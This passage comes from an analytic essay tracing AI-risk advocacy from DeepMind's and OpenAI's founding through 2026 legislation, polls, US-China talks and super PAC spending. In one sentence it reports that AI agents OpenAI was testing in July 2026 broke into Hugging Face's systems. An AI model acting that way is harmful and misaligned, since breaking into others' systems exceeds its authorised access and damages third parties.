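Not everyone was persuaded. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical", according to a journalist's message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Even sympathetic listeners could find the subject too strange. Dylan Matthews of Vox attended a 2015 conference of effective altruists where AI catastrophe was a major topic. henryaj recounts in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that Matthews later admitted he had not taken the idea seriously because it was weird. A reporter who had gone to such a conference was unusually easy to reach, so his reaction suggests that a mass campaign that year would have had difficulty persuading the public.

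### The White House in 2016

Some warnings also reached the US government. Tech Times' *Elon Musk Says He Warned Obama About AI Risks* (2026) reports Musk's testimony that he warned President Obama in 2015. In 2016, the White House held public workshops on AI and published two documents that October.

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* accepted the view of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superhuman AI should have little impact on current policy. The second document, the research plan from the task force that Matheny co-chaired, made AI safety and security one of its seven strategies. It called for research on systems that rewrite their own software and on giving AI values compatible with people's. The Trump administration kept the safety strategy when it revised the plan in 2019.

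This is some evidence against the belief that officials could not understand the problem. They had heard the argument and set it aside because the experts they trusted thought the danger was remote. The workshops also did not set off the kind of government race that Tomasik's friend had feared. But a research plan does not bind companies, and the officials' reasoning suggests that campaigners would have had to convince more AI researchers before they could get laws passed. That supports the early field's preference for talking to researchers, at least up to 2016.

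### How DeepMind's founders met their investor

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, discussed the danger of AI in public before the company existed. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, described a talk on machine superintelligence that Legg gave to about 50 people in London. In a 2025 post, Dai adds that Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000. Yudkowsky still wanted to speed AI up at that time, so if the story is right, Legg was attracted by enthusiasm for AI rather than by a warning about it.

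Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, needed money. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, reported that Yudkowsky introduced him to Thiel. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for their meeting, at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house in 2010, and planned to win him over by talking about chess. In Hodson's account, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the 2010 Singularity Summit, mainly because he wanted a minute with Thiel. The two accounts are compatible, and in both the Singularity Institute's circle played an important part. Thiel provided £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

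Hassabis found an investor through the institute, but he already wanted to build AI. In 1997 he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the greatest human Go player, and Hodson writes that he planned his career around AI from then on.

DeepMind then spread the concern to others. Around 2012, Musk told Hassabis that he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that superhuman machines might follow people there and destroy them. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk had not thought of this, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

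Concern about the risks also affected the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014. The founders insisted that nobody use the company's technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions. Founders who had never heard the warnings would probably have taken Facebook's offer.

### Fear and rivalry at OpenAI

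Testifying against OpenAI in 2026, Elon Musk said he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than machines. The Indian Express quoted him as saying that OpenAI exists because of this insult (*Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*). Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026) reported in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* that he wanted an open-source non-profit as a counterpoint to Google.

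Musk's story calls for some caution because he told it while trying to show that OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. The jury rejected his lawsuit that May (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The dates also fit poorly. Metz and colleagues place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, but Altman had proposed the laboratory to him on 25 May, and Musk had agreed to an outline of it on 24 June. The quarrel may have repeated an earlier one. Even so, emails from the time are better evidence than testimony given eleven years later.

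The emails support the claim that fear of AI mattered. Altman told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In a November 2015 email, which OpenAI (2024) later published, he proposed requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, a LessWrong copy of the emails, noted that both men had read *Superintelligence* and had met Bostrom at least once that year. But in his June email Altman also described the mission as creating the first general AI, which fit his earlier wish to build it before Google did.

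Altman was also planning to engage politically, through a public letter on regulation, but he suggested waiting to release it until the laboratory was running because he suspected more people would support it then. Musk agreed. The delay may have been good tactics, but it meant they would start building before they asked for rules.

In January 2016, an acquaintance warned Musk that making AI open-source could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, replied that OpenAI would share less as powerful AI came closer, but that openness helped with recruitment for now. The next month, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should do whatever it took to hire the best people. Less than three months after OpenAI's launch, competition with DeepMind was thus driving up OpenAI's spending, even though the founders of both companies were worried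 about AI's dangers.

### Building AI and warning about it

Byrnes separated MIRI's attempt to build a Friendly AI from its warnings about the danger, noting that MIRI could have made the attempt without giving talks or introducing people to investors. He guessed that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail and never saw it as a rival, since DeepMind's technical approach was quite different. Byrnes thought there was a strong case on the face of it that publicity had brought advanced AI closer. But publicity had also helped create the field of alignment research, and he was inclined to think people should hear about a threat to their lives.

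Both companies' histories fit this distinction. Hassabis benefited from an introduction and a conference, while Musk and Altman reacted to a book and to Google's success. None of them seems to have been racing against MIRI.

It is much harder to say what would have happened without the warnings. Thiel backed DeepMind partly because investing in AI was so unusual in 2010, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company. By late 2012 he found it too expensive and too mainstream to invest again. Around then Google paid $44 million to hire the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, after bidding against Baidu and Microsoft. None of these companies needed Yudkowsky to tell them that AI was valuable. If Hassabis had not met Thiel, he might have found the money a couple of years later, or gone to work for one of these companies.

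The warnings probably mattered more to OpenAI, because its founders already had successful careers elsewhere and gave the danger as a reason for starting it. But without DeepMind, Google might have seemed less threatening, and Musk might have had no reason to fund a competitor. A small change in 2010 could therefore have had large effects by 2022, and nobody can trace them with much confidence. The publicity that led to OpenAI also had good effects, since it produced FLI's research grants.

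Henryaj admits that the counterfactual is unknown but thinks secrecy might have been wiser, citing the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb and urged his colleagues not to spread the idea. But films and novels had already spread the idea that machines might overtake people, and silence from a few non-profits would not have removed it. Secrecy makes more sense for technical results, such as the specific finding Szilard wanted to hide.

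The people who responded by building AI were investors and technologists, whom the field had deliberately courted. Neither company came out of a campaign aimed at voters or legislators. A louder public campaign would also have reached investors and might have inspired more companies, but these two cases are stronger evidence against private introductions than against public warnings.

### What Americans thought in 2018

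The best survey of the period suggests that many people would have accepted the basic message. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Of those surveyed, 82% agreed that robots or AI require careful management, while 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it.

People were less keen on developing machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. Of those surveyed, 31% supported it and 27% opposed it, a gap only slightly larger than the sampling error.

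| Expected effect | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% |
| On balance good | 21% |
| On balance bad | 22% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 12% |

The remaining 40% chose a neutral answer or did not know. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028, so most people didn't consider the prospect absurd or far away.

This survey is better evidence than Grace's conversations with strangers, because its sample was large and it took place four years before ChatGPT. It also counts against Elmore's view that the public dismissed the danger as science fiction until 2023. But these questions did not measure how much respondents cared, so Kwa's doubts about the public's priorities still apply.

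### Two earlier campaigns by scientists

Scientists have sometimes won restrictions on their own work, and how long that took gives a rough idea of what an early AI campaign could have expected.

| Campaign | Beginning | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists on recombinant DNA | Public letter, July 1974 | Voluntary moratorium within months | US federal guidelines, June 1976 (2 years) |
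| Atomic scientists | After Hiroshima, August 1945 | US law putting civilians in charge of atomic energy, 1946 (1 year) | Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 (18 years); Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 (23 years) |
| FLI and its allies on AI | Open letter, January 2015 | Research grants, 2015 | No binding law on superhuman AI by November 2022 (nearly 8 years) |

The biologists acted fastest. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on safety precautions for different kinds of experiment. The National Institutes of Health then turned these precautions into guidelines for the research it funded. Because it funded much of the field, most laboratories had to comply.

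FLI copied this example by holding a conference at Asilomar in January 2017. The conference produced 23 principles for AI, including one that developers should not cut corners on safety to compete. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but no agency had comparable power over Google's or Facebook's research budget. AI companies already funded their own research, and they expected to profit from it much sooner than the biologists of 1975 did.

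In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, worried about biology experiments at Harvard, halted the riskier ones and appointed a panel of ordinary residents to study the question. After several months, the panel recommended allowing the research with a few extra safeguards. This is encouraging for people who trust the public, because residents with no training in the subject learned enough to make a moderate decision, though it helped that the danger was local and fairly specific.

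The atomic scientists had a harder task. Some of them, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, helped design a plan to put dangerous nuclear work under an international agency. As Joy recounts, a version of the plan went to the United Nations in June 1946, but member countries never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The later treaties were only partly the scientists' achievement, because the Cuban missile crisis and public fear of radioactive fallout had also given governments reasons to limit testing.

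Joy thought restraint had been easier in 1945 than it would be for newer technologies, because nuclear weapons needed rare materials, their tests were easy to detect, and military work was reasonably separate from commercial work. Companies develop AI for profit, and a dangerous program can look much like a harmless one. But by 2022 the largest systems needed scarce chips and enormous data centres, so in that respect a campaign for controls would have been more practical than when Joy wrote.

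The physicists also had evidence that the early AI campaigners lacked, because nobody could call the atomic bomb science fiction after August 1945. The scientists who had built it could speak with an authority that no one at MIRI or FHI had. Even so, it took 18 years to get a partial test ban.

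## What happened after the field turned to governments and the public

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would now take priority over its research. Harlan Stewart, a new member of its communications team, wrote in the institute's newsletter that MIRI made the change because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI for a very long time.

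MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to prevent a catastrophe, but every other plan it knew of looked even worse. It had become much less hopeful about research and slightly more hopeful about politics, from which it had previously expected almost nothing. One staff member disagreed with the move towards policy work, believing that MIRI was still best suited to research and that government advisers would respond better to technical evidence than to philosophical arguments.

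The events of 2023 gave MIRI new hope. In March, Yudkowsky wrote an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. It was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. In December, Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues invited MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, to a forum on "doomsday scenarios". According to Stewart, Schumer began by asking the guests how likely they thought such a scenario was.

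GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also surprised some of MIRI's staff, who had expected less capable systems. MIRI therefore became more hopeful about politics in the same year that everyone could see what AI could do. It is hard to tell whether officials were responding to the argument or to the products, and the same is true of almost everything that followed.

### The letters and summits of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Stuart Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. No leading company paused. Elon Musk, who had also signed, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

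In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, perhaps partly because it didn't commit them to any specific action. But it made it much harder for officials to dismiss the danger as the worry of a few eccentrics.

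The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that AI might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, but Britain also founded a public institute to test advanced models, and the United States soon set up its own. Paul Christiano, a technical safety researcher, became the American institute's head of AI safety in 2024, so some of the field's technical experience was useful to governments.

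Official interest was easy to reverse. Shortly before the summit, President Biden had ordered developers to tell the government about their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. At a summit in Paris the next month, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration.

### A veto in California and the laws that followed

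California's SB 1047 came closer to what safety advocates wanted than any earlier American bill. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The legislature passed it in August 2024 over the objections of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

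A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require a company to hold back a dangerous model, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is little for a company that spends billions on computing. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, written by state legislator Alex Bores.

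Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Many state bills cover topics such as deepfakes or children's safety, so the total is a poor measure of how seriously legislators take the risk of extinction.

The European Union went further than the American states. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

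The European rules also allow a comparison between voluntary promises and law. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with the act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. One would expect this from Scott Alexander's argument about careful companies. But the act applies to Meta whether or not it signs the code.

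### Demands for a ban and promises of restraint

Some in the field thought such laws were far too weak. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argued for an international halt. In October FLI released its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superhuman AI until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who had advised Obama and Biden.

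This campaign directly reached at least one well-known politician, Senator Bernie Sanders, who met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026, according to Transformer. Joining a movement takes much more commitment than signing a statement, and a protest outside Anthropic's office the next month, where Soares spoke, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

AI company leaders began to call for restraint after their models caused trouble. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay proposing that outside evaluators work within AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should set a safer pace. But *Most Americans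 think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage.

At the end of that month six companies, including Meta and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that promised internal controls and outside audits. No court can enforce it. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, Trump called it a "constitution" by which the companies would police themselves, although he had also called warnings about AI a "hoax". The accord is broader than earlier promises because less cautious companies also signed it, but it is weaker than the California and European laws.

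### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI, although many early writers had thought an agreement with China was out of reach. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the first meeting by November.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to make sure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

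These talks show that American and Chinese leaders are willing to discuss controlling AI with each other, which some people in the field had doubted. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding on military AI did not appear in any written statement. The understanding concerns how armies use AI and does not limit what companies may build. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect it, but he also wanted American companies to keep their lead. Trump has declared the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's term for AI in general. Biden and Xi had already reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024, so progress since then has been slow.

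American policy on chips does not fit a simple race either. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A government determined to win would presumably keep its best equipment away from its rival. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by May officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then.

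In November 2026, amid a scandal over Nvidia's ties to a suspected chip smuggler, the administration acted against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad. House leaders of both parties supported adding stricter controls to the annual defence bill. Commercial interests had weakened the race for a time, then suspicion of China strengthened it. Tomasik and Miller had expected governments to follow strategic incentives much more consistently.

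### What Americans think of AI

The field's critics and defenders had both guessed how the public would react, and polls now provide much better evidence. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov (2026) give results from before the summer's hacking incidents. Ortutay and Sanders described the September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, and The Pulse of NH reported an autumn poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos. NBC asked voters about AI in its exit poll at the midterm elections on 3 November, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* gives the wording of the answers.

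| Poll | Who and when | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | Pace of AI | Too quick 63%, about right 19%, too slow 2%, not sure 16% |
| YouGov | US adults, 29 May–1 June 2026 | Pace of AI | Too quick: Democrats 71%, Republicans 66%, independents 59% |
| AP-NORC | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Pace of AI | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
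| ABC, *Post* and Ipsos | US adults, autumn 2026 | Effect on society | Bad 57%, good 42% |
| ABC, *Post* and Ipsos | US adults, autumn 2026 | Risk of human extinction from AI | High risk 33% |
| NBC exit poll | Voters, November 2026 | Importance of AI and data centres to their vote | "Crucial" or "a major factor" 56% |

About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 82% said AI and robots needed careful management. The questions differ, but most Americans seem to have wanted caution long before they had used a chatbot. They now care more about the issue. In 2018 there was little sign that AI would affect how anyone voted, but by 2026 more than half of voters said it had strongly affected their choice.

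Even so, the public's main worries differ from the field's. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65% a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. The figure for extinction was well below both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is less than MIRI or FLI has asked for.

Elmore had warned that people would come to like and depend on AI products, which would make a campaign harder. So far, people are using AI more, but their opinion of it has not improved. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that chatbot use has risen substantially since 2024 and that roughly a quarter of adults use chatbots daily, yet more people expect AI to have a negative effect on society than a positive one. Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 now think AI does more harm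 than good, up from 27% in 2024.

The public also shares some of the early field's distrust of government. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence that the US government can regulate AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI. People can want the government to act and still doubt its competence, so a campaigner who convinces them that AI is dangerous may still have to convince them that the government can regulate it.

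### The industry's money

The companies responded to the threat of regulation with political spending, as Elmore and others had expected, but AI money funded both sides. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules. Its main opponent, Public First, is partly funded by Anthropic and wants stricter ones. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports their results in the midterm elections.

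| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 (85%), with two races undecided | 10 (59%) |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described AI groups changing their tactics in response to hostility from both parties. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, only 5% of the groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

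The two groups fought hardest over Bores, the author of New York's AI law, when he ran for Congress. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost his primary in June. One critic of the industry said Leading the Future's campaign was meant to scare other legislators away from regulating AI. If so, it partly backfired. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, and Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI.

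Campaign spending also did not always secure loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Wiener will enter Congress with Public First's help.

This changes the debate about inside and outside games. Ngo had complained that people in the field were afraid to criticise AI companies, but Public First, the largest electoral campaign for regulation, now depends partly on money from one of them, Anthropic. The campaign gains resources that none could have raised in 2015, but it may find it harder to support a law that Anthropic dislikes, and nobody has yet tested whether it would.

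### Attempts to override the states

The industry's supporters have put much of their effort into stopping states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties had opposed the ban, so the vote reflected the states' desire to keep their powers as well as senators' worries about AI.

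Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal money for broadband. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that after xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's broad 2024 AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. The Federal Trade Commission also proposed a policy under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's.

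A House bill might have satisfied the industry more fully. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a federal framework that would override state laws for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, the pair introduced a version called the FRONTIER Act. It applied only to developers training models with more than 10^26 operations and would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports.

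After the elections, Trahan published a new outline that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that it would also require companies to disclose when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Even some state Republicans oppose a broad federal override. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quoted the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

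The Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House when everyone is present, so the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. Large public majorities have made it hard to abolish state laws, but they have not yet produced a federal law.

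### Party divisions and violence

Yudkowsky worried in 2007 that people stop reasoning well about an issue once it has two political camps. AI may be becoming such an issue. In YouGov's late spring poll, Democrats were five percentage points more likely than Republicans to say AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll in September, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with only about half of Republicans. The two pollsters worded their questions differently, so this is not proof that the gap is growing, but Trump's opposition to a slowdown could plausibly have widened it.

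Politicians also have new reasons to take sides. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats in several states attacked data centres and AI billionaires during the midterms. At the same time, two Democrats and a Republican started a House caucus on AI safety, which soon had more than two dozen members. AI safety is not yet a partisan issue, though an alliance with campaigners against Big Tech could make it look like one.

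On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a list of other AI executives' addresses in his bag. Transformer reported that he had written online about extinction from AI and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

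Some people outside the field celebrated the attack in social media posts. Within the next two days, police arrested two other people for shooting at Altman's house. The two reportedly had no connection with the first suspect.

The case gives some support to people who feared that alarming the public could be dangerous. Transformer argued almost the opposite, that the field had frightened people without building a movement in which they could do something useful. It pointed out that decades of climate campaigning have not led to comparable attacks on oil executives. Both explanations rest on very few cases, and a single attacker can't show which is right. But campaigners control their own language. The Center for AI Safety dismissed its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings surfaced of him talking about burning down AI laboratories.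 Sherman later said he regretted the remarks.

### The early beliefs about politics and the evidence since

The table sets the reasons people gave for avoiding politics beside what has happened since 2023.

| Earlier belief | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will not understand the danger | Trump called warnings a "hoax"; the United States has no federal law on catastrophic risks from AI | The Bletchley declaration; public testing institutes; the EU AI Act |
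| Governments that understand AI will race to build it | Trump rejects a slowdown because of China; the United States restricts exports of chips | The United States approved large chip sales to China; Trump and Xi discussed keeping AI under human control |
| Rules will bind only careful developers | No leading company obeyed the 2023 pause letter; Meta refused the EU's voluntary code | The EU and California laws cover large developers whatever their attitude to safety |
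| Agreement with China is out of reach | No written agreement limits the development of AI | China signed at Bletchley and agreed to regular talks |
| The public will not care enough to matter | Extinction ranks below jobs and hacking; only small crowds attend protests about it | AI strongly influenced more than half of voters in 2026 |
| Politics will damage the field's own judgement | The parties may be dividing; one alleged attacker had read and written about extinction | Members of both parties still work together on safety bills |

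The early belief that governments could not understand the danger has proved the least accurate. Ministers and senators followed the basic argument once they were willing to listen, although they have not acted quickly. Another early claim was that restrictions would bind only careful developers. That was true of voluntary promises, but laws have largely bound other developers too, at least inside the countries that pass them.

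The belief that a race is unavoidable is harder to judge. Neither country has agreed to slow down, but neither has behaved like the players in Grace's game, who know the payoffs and respond to them exactly. The United States tightened and loosened its restrictions for reasons that included lobbying, scandal and elections. A government that acts for such reasons may be open to persuasion, but any agreement it makes is also less reliable, since the next government may abandon it.

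### How much was due to advocacy

People in the field had the most influence on the contents of the new laws. Safety advocates helped write requirements in SB 1047, and after the governor vetoed it, the same senator introduced SB 53. California might have regulated AI anyway after ChatGPT, but without these advocates it would probably have concentrated on deepfakes, discrimination and jobs, as many other states have.

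The European case is more useful for judging the early field, because some of the work came before ChatGPT. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the first draft had no rules for general-purpose models. FLI soon asked for such rules, and EU governments were discussing them by 2022. ChatGPT then made the question much more urgent. Europe could act fairly quickly because a bill was already moving through its institutions and advocates had already made the case for including general-purpose models.

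The field has probably had much less influence on public opinion. The share of adults under 30 who told Gallup that AI did more harm than good did not rise straight after the warnings of 2023. It went from 30% that year to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. During those last two years, people saw more capable systems, worried about finding work and learned of data centres planned near their homes. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Few of those voters are likely to have been thinking of MIRI's arguments about superhuman AI.

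Most of the public's unease came before the incidents of 2026, so those incidents do not explain it either. In February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, Pew found that 63% of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC found 64% in September. Excluding undecided respondents raises Pew's figure to 75%, so there is no sign of a large increase over the summer. The incidents seem to have had more effect on company leaders and the White House, who acted within weeks.

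The field also cannot claim much credit for the midterm results. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The 56% in the exit poll were also answering a question about AI and data centres together, so a voter who disliked the noise and electricity use of a local data centre would be counted along with one who feared extinction.

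A campaign in 2005 could not have pointed to the products or incidents that came later, and in 2016 the experts advising the White House still thought general AI was decades away. The response since 2023 is therefore poor evidence that the public or Congress would have acted in those years. It is better evidence that preparing was valuable, because after ChatGPT governments needed bills, testing methods and staff within months, and they took many of them from the small number of people already working on the problem.
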